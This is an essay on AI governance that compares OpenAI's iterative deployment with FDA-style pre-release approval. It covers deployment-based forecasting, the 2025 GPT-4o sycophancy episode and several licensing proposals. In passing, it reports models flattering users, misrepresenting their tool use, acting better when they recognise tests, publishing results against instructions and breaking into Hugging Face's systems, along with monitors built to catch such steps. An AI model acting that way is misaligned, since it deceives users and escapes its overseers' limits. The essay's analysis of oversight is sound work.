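| 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in 330,000 |
| 3 million | 95% | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 million | almost 100% | 1 in 33 million |

A developer that sees no failures in 10,000 tests can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 3,300. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 30,000 failures.

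ChatGPT's scale is well beyond the bottom row. It had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each user had sent one message a week, a one-in-a-million failure would have occurred about 500 times a week.

However, a company can learn from a failure only if it notices it. Nobody reads 100 million conversations, so companies use automated graders. If a grader caught all 100 real failures in those conversations but also wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and only about 1 in 100 of its warnings would be genuine. The formula also assumes that uses are random and independent, but someone trying to misuse a model keeps rewording a request until it works, and may find a one-in-a-million failure in an afternoon.

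Developers may also be able to learn about rare failures without waiting for them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each test query would produce a bad answer, even when the model hadn't given one. The risk of the worst query in a sample grows predictably with the sample's size, so they could forecast behaviour such as helping users with dangerous chemical synthesis across as many as 1,000 times more queries than they had tested. A developer that runs 100,000 tests could in principle forecast failures in 100 million uses, but only the kinds of failure it has thought to look for.

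### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has measured how much its usage records help it predict the behaviour of the next model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write its own. Automated graders counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. The researchers treated these counts as forecasts and compared them with the new model's behaviour after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

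OpenAI usually tests a new model on prompts that have caused trouble before. The researchers compared this method with replayed conversations on 13 cases in which a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. The replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases. The difficult prompts did so in 7, about as many as expected by chance.

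The forecasts did less well against the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. The replayed conversations came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and their average score across all 20 was no better. They were closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed substantially. This result is less damaging to the case for deployment than it looks, because the simple method also requires knowing how often the previous model misbehaved in real use, and only OpenAI knows that. The result also suggests that OpenAI is right about continuity when the steps between models are small, since the previous model's record was a good guide to the next one's.

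The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, 21 times as many. They traced most of their largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and the real product. With a perfect reproduction of the product, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Even so, a 21-fold error is far too large for a decision about a serious risk.

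Replayed real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it classed about 5 percent of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for genuine ones, but it recognised nearly all of the traditional tests.

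Even simulated deployment can't find very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. OpenAI therefore recommends continuing to search deliberately for the worst cases.

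### What outsiders can learn without the data

Williams and colleagues say the strongest evidence about how a model will behave comes from private usage data, "which is available only to AI developers". But two members of the same team found that outsiders can predict a model's behavior surprisingly well without it.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free access to a chatbot. The researchers had recent OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were typically within about a factor of three of the real failure rates, even though the conversations were two to three years old and some contained only a greeting. In the direct comparison by Williams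 and colleagues, the average error was 2.4-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with OpenAI's own recent data.

For ordinary chat, then, OpenAI's private data gives it a modest advantage. The advantage is much greater when models use tools and work on their own. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most related to such work, such as misrepresenting whether a task was finished, the errors with WildChat were about 37 times larger than for the other kinds. WildChat's old conversations contain almost nothing like this work, because few people in 2023 were handing a chatbot hours of it. The risks that worry regulators most are likely to come from this kind of use.

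Outsiders also depended on OpenAI to learn that the public conversations were useful for forecasting. Sheahan and Carroll could check the forecasts only because they had the real failure rates. This dependence need not continue, since other companies could check public datasets against their own records and publish the results without releasing private conversations.

### What OpenAI learned from its own staff in 2026

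OpenAI's best example of learning from deployment came before any public release. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model the company had trained to work on difficult problems for very long periods without help. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access and monitored the model, which took unwanted actions that existing tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually gave up when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

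OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in use. It had also noticed that its models tended to forget instructions during long tasks, and trained the new one to remember them. Its older controls checked one action at a time, so a series of individually acceptable steps could lead to a result nobody would have approved. The company added a monitor that follows the whole series and can stop the work and alert the user.

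OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

The episode supports the claim that real use reveals failures that tests miss. But OpenAI is the only source for it, and a test on a small set of old failures can't show that the safeguards will catch new ones. The episode also supports trying out models on a small group before releasing them widely, and gives no reason to think that OpenAI needed the public to find these problems. The same logic would support a regulator requiring a period of monitored internal use before release.

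### When users' approval misled OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI's deployment data made one of its models worse. The company released an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April, and the updated model flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also confirmed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

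The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a model that learns from their ratings will tend to agree more. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

OpenAI's checks before the release should have given it a chance to notice the flattery. Its automated tests looked good, but none of them measured flattery. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

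OpenAI saw that something was wrong within two days of the release. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly point to this speed. By comparison, a drug regulator took more than three years to remove Makena from the market after a trial found no benefit.

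But the failure wasn't rare, so rarity does not explain why OpenAI missed it. Checking a few hundred ordinary conversations for flattery would probably have revealed it. OpenAI had usage data but misread it, because the users whom the flattery would harm were also the ones rating the answers.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to block releases over behaviour problems such as deception or flattery, even if the metrics looked good, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also planned an optional early phase in which users could try new versions and comment on them.

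### Whether usage data keeps competitors behind

If usage data gave the companies with the most users a growing lead in safety, the argument for trusting those companies would be stronger, but they would also be harder to replace if they turned out to be careless.

Researchers have suggested reasons to expect such a lead. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) examines activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. It argues that ChatGPT reduces the public text that competitors could train on while OpenAI collects private conversations, and that this may give OpenAI "a compounding advantage". *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) points out that the same improvement to a model is worth more to a bigger company. If it raises usage by 5 percent, a company with 100 times as many users gains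 100 times as much.

These are hypotheses about competition, and there seems to be no direct measurement of how much a company's models improve with each additional million users. The value of more conversations probably depends on what the company wants to know. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake in 1 percent of conversations. A sample of 10,000 conversations will contain about 100 examples, enough to estimate the rate as somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2 percent. A sample 100 times as large would give a more precise estimate, but the added precision would rarely change a decision. More data is more useful for finding rare failures, because a company with ten times as many conversations can detect failures that are ten times rarer.

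The data also becomes less useful as it ages, so a company has to keep its users to keep its lead. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's time in use than from one model to the next, and concluded that forecasts would probably improve if they used only the most recent conversations. The WildChat results support this, since old conversations were still useful for predicting chat but of little use for newer kinds of work.

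ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in early 2025, but OpenAI was still in a close race with Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. This is weak evidence against a strong compounding effect from deployment, because money, chips, researchers and many other things also affect the race.

### Sudden jumps and permanent harm

Critics of the continuity argument doubt that one model is always a good guide to the next. Robert Trager, co-director of an AI governance centre at Oxford University, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. Some of OpenAI's systems may differ greatly from earlier ones. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 as plausible examples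 of past jumps. The most worrying jump would be one where a model becomes much more dangerous and the old safety methods stop working, and thezvi thinks the two could easily happen together.

OpenAI's long-running model shows that this concern is reasonable. It reacted to obstacles differently from its predecessors, and tests that suited the earlier models missed the problem. OpenAI can reply that it found the problem anyway because it had started with a small group. If jumps are likely, a developer has more reason to expand access slowly and less reason to rely on the previous model's record when deciding when to expand. Thezvi similarly accepts iterative deployment, provided that the company also uses it to decide when to stop.

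A worse difficulty is that somebody has to suffer a failure before a company can learn from it. The harm from the flattering version of GPT-4o was tolerable, and OpenAI could restore the old version. But if a model helped someone start an epidemic once in every million uses, 100 million uses would produce about 100 such failures, and even one would be too many. Detecting a failure after release is less useful the more harm it could do.

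OpenAI does not propose to learn about catastrophes in this way. It says that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it would probably test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release only the model's outputs. It can also learn from misuse that its safeguards block, without anyone getting hurt. These are good replies, but they depend on the company recognising the danger beforehand, and deployment was supposed to provide that knowledge.

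Limited access also does not prevent every irreversible effect. During an internal test in 2026, OpenAI's long-running model had instructions to share its results only within the company, but it also published them on a public website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries to a public contest. This did no harm, because the method was just a better way to train a small language model. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, while trying to complete a task, was also unreleased. OpenAI has since acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

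Thezvi argues that a developer can responsibly take more risks with closed deployment to a controlled group than with open deployment to the public, because the developer has better options if something goes wrong. Publishing a model's weights removes most of those options, since the developer can't recall the copies.

### Users as test subjects

People in a drug trial know they are in one and have to agree to it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public" and that no other industry would be allowed to do it.

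The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. Drug companies and the FDA also learn about rare side effects from ordinary patients through post-market surveillance. Most chatbot users know that chatbots make mistakes. OpenAI's research on replayed conversations used only data from people who had allowed it, and excluded business customers.

However, permission to use someone's data is different from permission to try out a new model on them. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and did not describe it adequately in its release notes. Hundreds of millions of people were using a model with a new personality, and most had no way of knowing. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle changes and to list known limitations. Its optional early testing phase comes closer to consent, although the volunteers may differ from the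 people most at risk, such as users in distress.

Users' consent can't cover everyone a model might harm. If a model helps a criminal attack a hospital's computers, the patients are harmed without having agreed to the risk.

### Private data and the choice of judge

A regulator with access to OpenAI's deployment data could know much of what the company knows. The company's advantage comes partly from skill and experience, but also from its control over who sees its records. Critics can therefore accept everything OpenAI says about the value of deployment data and conclude that the company should have to share it.

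Companies have legitimate reasons to be careful with these records, which are full of private conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead publish its forecasts of how often a new model will misbehave, then publish the actual rates after release, so that outsiders could see how accurate the forecasts were. The company would still choose which kinds of misbehaviour to count and would run the graders itself.

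OpenAI has also begun to give a few outsiders access to the kind of information that the argument for company judgment relies on. Evaluators from Apollo Research, working inside the company, will examine evidence from internal use as well as from training. According to thezvi, OpenAI is giving them records of behaviour that its monitoring systems flagged, and one of the claims they will assess is that its models have never tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use.

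Governments may lack people who could make sense of the data. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay by a former White House staff member, says that nobody the author knows in the Trump administration has worked on frontier AI. This gives some support to Schmidt's low opinion of government expertise, although a government could hire experts if it paid for them.

Even perfect information wouldn't make a company a neutral judge. OpenAI had more evidence about GPT-4o than any regulator could have had, including a warning from its own testers, but it weighed that evidence badly and released an update to the model because the people trying it seemed pleased. A regulator might have made the same mistake, but it would not have had the same commercial interest in pleasing users.

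OpenAI no longer argues that companies should be the only judges of safety. In September 2026 it called for international standards on what counts as good evidence of safety, and said that government institutions and a federal framework could help regulate AI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. That month Altman described the government's voluntary pre-release review of GPT-6 Astra as a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The strongest statements that companies know best date from 2023 and 2025.

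### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

In its 2025 post, OpenAI used GPT-2 as an example of its old way of thinking, saying it had treated the model with "outsized caution" because it expected AGI to arrive suddenly. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, and in February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the full model because it feared malicious uses. Many academics thought the fear was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released a partial version and, months later, the whole model, and the wave of misuse it had feared did not arrive.

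Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the decisions about GPT-2, accused the company of rewriting history. He told Nolan that OpenAI released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, so the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He also said that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden jump.

The facts mostly support Brundage. A company that releases a model in steps and watches for misuse is doing what OpenAI now recommends, and in 2019 nobody knew that the results would be reassuring. Thezvi similarly argues that the purpose of a gradual release is to test whether a model is harmless while the developer can still stop. OpenAI also seems to have softened the passage soon after publishing it. Thezvi quotes the company as saying that it "didn't release the model", but the current version reads "initially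 didn't release".

In OpenAI's defense, the post was about the reasons for caution, and caution also keeps a useful tool from people. Once OpenAI saw the results, it was also entitled to change its mind about how much caution GPT-2 had needed.

Brundage's main concern was about future models. He thought the post set up a "burden of proof" under which people who raise concerns are treated as alarmists and need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company will act. Iterative deployment does carry this risk, because a company that expects to learn about problems by releasing models can treat a lack of evidence of danger as a reason to release one, though by the 3/*n* rule this is often a weak reason.

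Since then OpenAI has taken back some of the burden. In November 2026 the company said it requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and accepted that this slows its releases. It still decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough.

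## The case for an agency that approves models before release

An approval agency would take the final judgment about a model's safety away from the company that built it. Lawyers and computer scientists were calling for one several years before ChatGPT appeared.

### How drug approval became a template

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt compared algorithms with the complicated drugs that the FDA reviews. Both can be black boxes, with visible inputs and outputs but no easy explanation of how one leads to the other. Tutt thought dangerous algorithms could cause crises like those the FDA had faced. In his view, the agency had overcome resistance because it could prevent health disasters and respond to those that occurred. Congress had strengthened the FDA only after medicines killed or deformed children, and Tutt wanted lawmakers to avoid repeating that history.

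The AI Now Institute, which collected early proposals, also quotes Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell, who called for FDA-style trials of algorithms. They wanted an agency with the FDA's authority and technical knowledge like that of the organisations that run the internet. Most code is harmless, so the agency would need criteria for deciding which algorithms to review more closely, much as the FDA examines drugs more strictly than dietary supplements.

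By 2023 the debate had moved to the most capable general-purpose models. When Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency that May, he suggested testing whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Altman had turned against compulsory vetting by 2025, but others also supported it in 2023. *Certified Safe* lists Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, among the public supporters of approval regulation.

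In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licence for companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or high-risk systems such as facial recognition. Under the framework from Blumenthal's office, an independent body would grant the licence to companies that maintained programmes for testing models before deployment, managing risks and reporting incidents. Meeting that condition with a good testing programme is easier than proving to a regulator that each model is safe.

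In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested a system closer to drug approval, in which a developer might need a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one at all. They noted that governments already require similar permission in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and cited a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of respondents supported pre-approval of certain AI systems.

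That December the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published *Safe before sale*, by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who studied what regulators of foundation models could learn from the FDA. Foundation models are trained on broad data, and other companies can adapt them to many tasks, so a fault in one can reach every product built on it. Stein and Dunlop argued that, beyond its power to refuse a product, the FDA has procedures, powers and a culture that help it find and reduce risks from before a drug is designed until long after it is sold.

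The AI Now Institute was more sceptical in its 2024 study of the FDA. It called an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and took no position on whether the United States needed a new agency. It thought FDA methods would work best on AI products with a definite use, such as reading X-rays, because a regulator can check whether they are safe and effective, but testers may never be able to list in advance all the harms a foundation model could do. AI Now therefore suggested that financial regulation might be a better guide for these models, though it still wanted developers to document them and their training data.

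Its account of why the FDA works is nevertheless one of the best arguments for approving frontier models.

### What a veto before release would change

When nobody knows whether a product is safe, an approval requirement keeps it off the market until the company shows that it is safe enough. Without that requirement, a regulator or an injured person usually has to show that the product caused harm. Frances Kelsey could refuse thalidomide without proving that it deformed unborn children, which she had no way of knowing in 1960. She knew only of reports of nerve problems in long-term users.

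Javorsky wants frontier developers to carry the same burden. In 2025, some companies could not rule out that their new models would help with biological weapons. Under an approval rule, they would have had to find the missing evidence or convince an agency that their safeguards made it unnecessary. A developer can take this approach voluntarily, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI itself decided that its safeguards were good enough for release.

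An agency that controls entry to the market also has much more power over companies than one that can only fine them. AI Now argues that rich technology companies include fines in their budgets. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $1 billion a month, and releasing it with a dangerous fault carries a one-in-five chance of a $50 million fine. The expected fine is $10 million, which the company would earn back in about seven hours. If an agency could refuse the model until the developer fixed the fault, a three-month delay would cost the company $3 billion, so it would have a good reason to look for the fault before applying.

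AI Now found that the FDA has much less power over a drug once it is in commercial use, and a worse record when it tries to act, as the Makena case illustrates. Javorsky asks how anyone could recall "bytes". Nobody can recall a model with downloadable weights, so approval before release matters most for those models. It also matters for models that run only on the developer's own computers, because the developer can withdraw them but may not want to.

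AI Now's most original argument is that the FDA makes companies produce knowledge. Amy Kapczynski, a law professor who advised on the study, points out that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The FDA also makes public some of the information in companies' internal documents and keeps databases of trials and harmful incidents. With that information, doctors can refuse to prescribe a drug and insurers can refuse to pay for it, even if the FDA has been too lenient.

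Little of this exists for AI. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, May 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight to industry. A regulator could require companies to submit what they know as a condition of approval. For example, if OpenAI had to include its deployment data in the application for its next model, the regulator could learn from that data too.

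AI Now would also require developers to provide evidence of their models' benefits. A regulator can't decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks if it has measured only the risks, and AI Now complains that policymakers often take the benefits for granted. This part of the FDA's test is hard to apply to a frontier model, because the developer would have to choose which of the model's thousands of uses to measure. But a developer that wants to release a model despite a serious remaining risk could at least say how the public would benefit.

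Finally, an approval rule applies to competitors too. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made some of their precautions depend on what competitors do, because they worry that caution will make them fall behind. A company loses much less by being careful if its competitors need the same approval. Javorsky argues that drug companies once had little reason to pay for expensive trials, since a competitor could skip them and sell first, and that the FDA ended this by making everyone run them. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, made a similar point in 2023 when he said that a pause in AI development could not work without governments.

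A US agency could impose this rule on any developer, American or foreign, that wanted American customers. It would have no authority over what a foreign developer sold elsewhere, and little control over weights published abroad.

Javorsky adds that approval creates trust, which helped make the United States the leader in biotechnology, with nearly 59 percent of the sector's global value in 2021. American drug companies also benefit from public research money and high prices, so FDA approval doesn't fully explain that lead. Hatheway makes the same argument about trust in AI, citing a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54 percent of people were wary of AI. Independent testing might reassure some of them, but the survey didn't measure whether it would. Javorsky concedes that regulators' fear of being blamed for a bad drug has made new drugs more expensive to develop.

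### Taking a model through *Certified Safe*

Most of these proposals describe an agency's powers but not its daily work. *Certified Safe* describes both. Its proposed process begins before there is a model to test. The process is based mainly on that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies types of aircraft, and has much in common with the FDA's.

Suppose an imaginary company, Alder, wants to train a model called Heron. The steps below come from *Certified Safe*, but the numbers and tests are made up.

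Any model that will take more than a certain large amount of computation to train must be certified. Alder plans to train Heron on 50,000 chips for 60 days, with each chip averaging 10^15 useful operations a second. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the run will take 50,000 × 10^15 × 5.2 million, or about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. If the threshold were 10^26, the level at which a 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs, Heron would need certification. Alder and the regulator can work this out from the plan alone.

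Alder needs a **training authorization** from the regulator before it can start training Heron, much as a drug company needs the FDA's clearance for a first trial in humans. Alder's application describes Heron, gives a training timeline and forecasts Heron's abilities. Alder expects Heron to solve 35 percent of the problems on a hacking test halfway through training and 50 percent at the end. Alder and the regulator agree on safety and security measures, and the regulator verifies that they are in place.

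**Monitored training.** Halfway through training, Heron solves 60 percent of the problems. It is more dangerous than Alder expected, so Alder can no longer rely on its forecasts for the rest of the run. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating a model's abilities at checkpoints, versions saved during training, so that the regulator can judge how predictable and manageable the progress is. Here the regulator might ask for better protection against theft before training continues, because Heron is already more valuable to a thief than Alder had planned for.

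During the run, the regulator and Alder also agree on how they will judge the finished model. The regulator lists what Heron must satisfy before Alder can legally release it, in a document called the Certification Basis. Alder plans an experiment for each item. Part of the list might look like this:

| Requirement | Alder's experiment | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot steal the weights | A hired team spends six weeks trying | The team fails |
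| Heron gives forbidden help with biological weapons in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts | Testers make 30,000 varied attempts | No attempt succeeds |
| Heron stops when its operator tells it to | Staff interrupt 3,000 long tasks | It stops every time |

The 30,000 comes from the 3/*n* rule, since 3 ÷ 30,000 is 1 in 10,000.

**Compliance.** Alder runs the experiments, and the regulator checks both the results and how Alder obtained them. In one of the 30,000 attempts, Heron gives forbidden help. That failure raises the highest plausible rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 1 in 6,300, so Heron misses the requirement. Alder improves its filters and runs 30,000 new attempts without a failure. Under its own rules, Alder might have decided that one failure in 30,000 was close enough, but here it had agreed to the limit before it saw the result.

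At release, the regulator issues a model deployment card, which sets the legal conditions for using Heron. The card can limit how Alder runs the model, though it can't name one specific use as a drug's label does. For example, the card might let Alder offer Heron through its own app and to business customers, but bar it from publishing the weights or letting Heron make payments without a person's approval.

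**Monitoring.** The regulator also issues instructions for continued safety, which list the precautions Alder must maintain after release. Alder might have to watch for attempts at misuse and report serious incidents.

*Certified Safe* gives several reasons to think that such an agency could work. Developers already build frontier models in roughly the same sequence, so a regulator can attach a check to each stage. Few companies can afford to build these models, so there would not be many to review. National security also requires protecting models from theft throughout development, which a check only at release would not do. Supporters can also point to aviation's safety record. *Certified Safe* counted only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than 10 million flights a year. A collision over Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people and made that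 record look less exceptional, though flying remained very safe.

The proposal acknowledges several difficulties. The first is that a company might use a model without permission, for instance internally. Alder's engineers could put Heron to work on the day training ended, and the regulator would have to find out. Writing the requirements is also difficult. The table has nothing on manipulation or on cheating in tests, and a regulator that left them out would certify a model that did both. No reliable experiment exists yet for some requirements. A computation threshold may also cover harmless models, and the process could slow American developers down.

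For these reasons *Certified Safe* recommends that governments, companies and researchers first prepare for approval by improving tests, deciding what makes a model ready for release, and finding ways to track large training runs. This is more modest than requiring approval immediately, but a government that faces a dangerous model before the preparations are complete would have no agency to turn to.

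### Kevin Hassett's comparison with an FDA drug

That situation arose in April 2026, when Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). Anthropic restricted access to the model, but no law required it to.

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order on future models that might create vulnerabilities. These models would go through a process and reach the public only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Taken literally, this would be approval regulation, because a company could not release a model without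 proof that it was safe.

Hassett did not say what would count as proof, or whether the government could block a model that failed. MeriTalk's *White House weighs safety reviews for frontier AI models* reported that the order would probably apply to Mythos first. The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) named a possible reviewer, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The day after Hassett spoke, Hatheway objected to a related plan in which officials would see new models early but might not be able to stop their release. She argued that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

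Unlike drug approval, the order that officials drafted was voluntary. According to Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, companies could choose whether to give the government access to their most advanced models for 90 days before launch, and the order ruled out any mandatory licence or permit. The National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic spying and codebreaking, would run classified tests. President Trump still called off the signing on 21 May, saying that the order "could have been a blocker". Görgen observes that the FDA has authority because it can't drop its approval process when drug companies find it inconvenient.

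The version that Trump signed in June cut the access period to "up to" 30 days and kept the system voluntary, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. In July the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, as PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reported. The Cato Institute argued that the government had created an FDA for AI in practice anyway. Such an informal system would lack the parts of drug approval that its supporters value most, such as a published standard of proof and a legal duty to refuse a product that doesn't meet it.

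Hassett's original idea may have been more popular than the order. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported a poll in which 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The wording probably raised support, since few people would want such a model released. The question also left out the difficult part, deciding whether a particular model is a threat.

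### Geoffrey Hinton's proposal

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, again compared AI with drugs in October 2026, on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. He said AI companies should have to convince a federal regulator that their products are safe before releasing them. Drug companies have to do "about $1 billion worth of work" to convince the FDA, he said, and a similar process "seems like the very least we should have for AI". Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reported his remarks shortly after OpenAI had held back a model that misrepresented its actions and exceeded its permissions.

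Under the proposal, OpenAI would no longer decide by itself when such a model was ready. In his remarks, Hinton did not say which models would need approval, what evidence would be enough, or whether an updated model would need a new application. The billion dollars was his estimate for drugs, and he did not say that AI companies should spend the same. If they did, testing a model would cost more than the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop one.

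Libnanews' *AI* reports that in an interview published on 3 November, Hinton called for an international authority that would weigh a model's expected benefits against its possible harms, using evidence from companies. This would address two weaknesses of his October version. An international body could regulate developers that sell only outside the United States, and models could meet a standard that takes benefits into account, whereas a test of "safe" alone might never allow a release. However, Hinton has not explained how governments would agree to create the authority and give it power over their own companies.

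He also worries about dangers that begin before release. Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’* describes his concern that AI could help researchers build better AI ever faster, and says that the break-in at Hugging Face made his case for testing more urgent. The model in that incident was unreleased, so a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented it. Under the training permission in *Certified Safe*, a regulator would have been in contact with the company earlier and could have asked how well the model was contained. A rule that applied only at release would also miss AI that speeds up AI research, because a developer can use such a model on its own work without selling it to anyone.

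### Pramila Jayapal's charter

On 1 October 2026 Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress from Seattle, proposed the National AI Charter Act, the broadest of the year's plans. According to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States, as national banks do. Risky systems would also have to be tested and approved before release, which her office compares with the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons.

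Some news reports called the plan a bill, but it is a framework for one that Jayapal has not yet introduced. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) gives the main terms:

- Congress itself would have to approve the charter of any AI company worth 1 billion dollars or more. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones, and every charter would need renewal after 10 years.
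- A company would have to demonstrate the safety of a high-risk system in an isolated government facility and get federal approval before releasing it.
- Officials and certified nonprofits could continue testing the system in use, and federal inspectors could order the company to shut it down.
- Executives would certify every quarter that the company was meeting its safety duties, and could face perjury charges if they lied.

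Jayapal's reasons are close to AI Now's. Her office argues that harm from AI can spread too fast for the authorities to stop it afterwards, and that fines neither repair the damage nor deter companies from causing more. A company that broke the terms of its charter could lose the right to operate, a far greater threat than a fine. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* reports that Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the plan and compared AI companies with banks, nuclear operators and drug makers, which must already accept public conditions before they can operate.

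Government testing in an isolated facility would go further than the FDA does, since the FDA reviews the results of trials that drug companies run themselves. It would give companies less opportunity to choose flattering tests. But the government would need its own experts, computers and security for all the high-risk systems it tested, and developers would have to hand over models they guard closely.

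Jayapal's standard for release is also stricter than the FDA's. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she writes that the charter would ban companies from deploying models with catastrophic risks, including any scenario in which AI could escape human control, help build weapons of mass destruction, or facilitate crime. The FDA accepts serious side effects if a drug does enough good, but Jayapal's article mentions no such comparison for these models. Nearly any capable chatbot could help someone write a fraudulent email, so a regulator that took "facilitate crime" literally would have to ban nearly all of them. Otherwise, it would have to decide how much help with crime is too much, and the article gives no measure for that.

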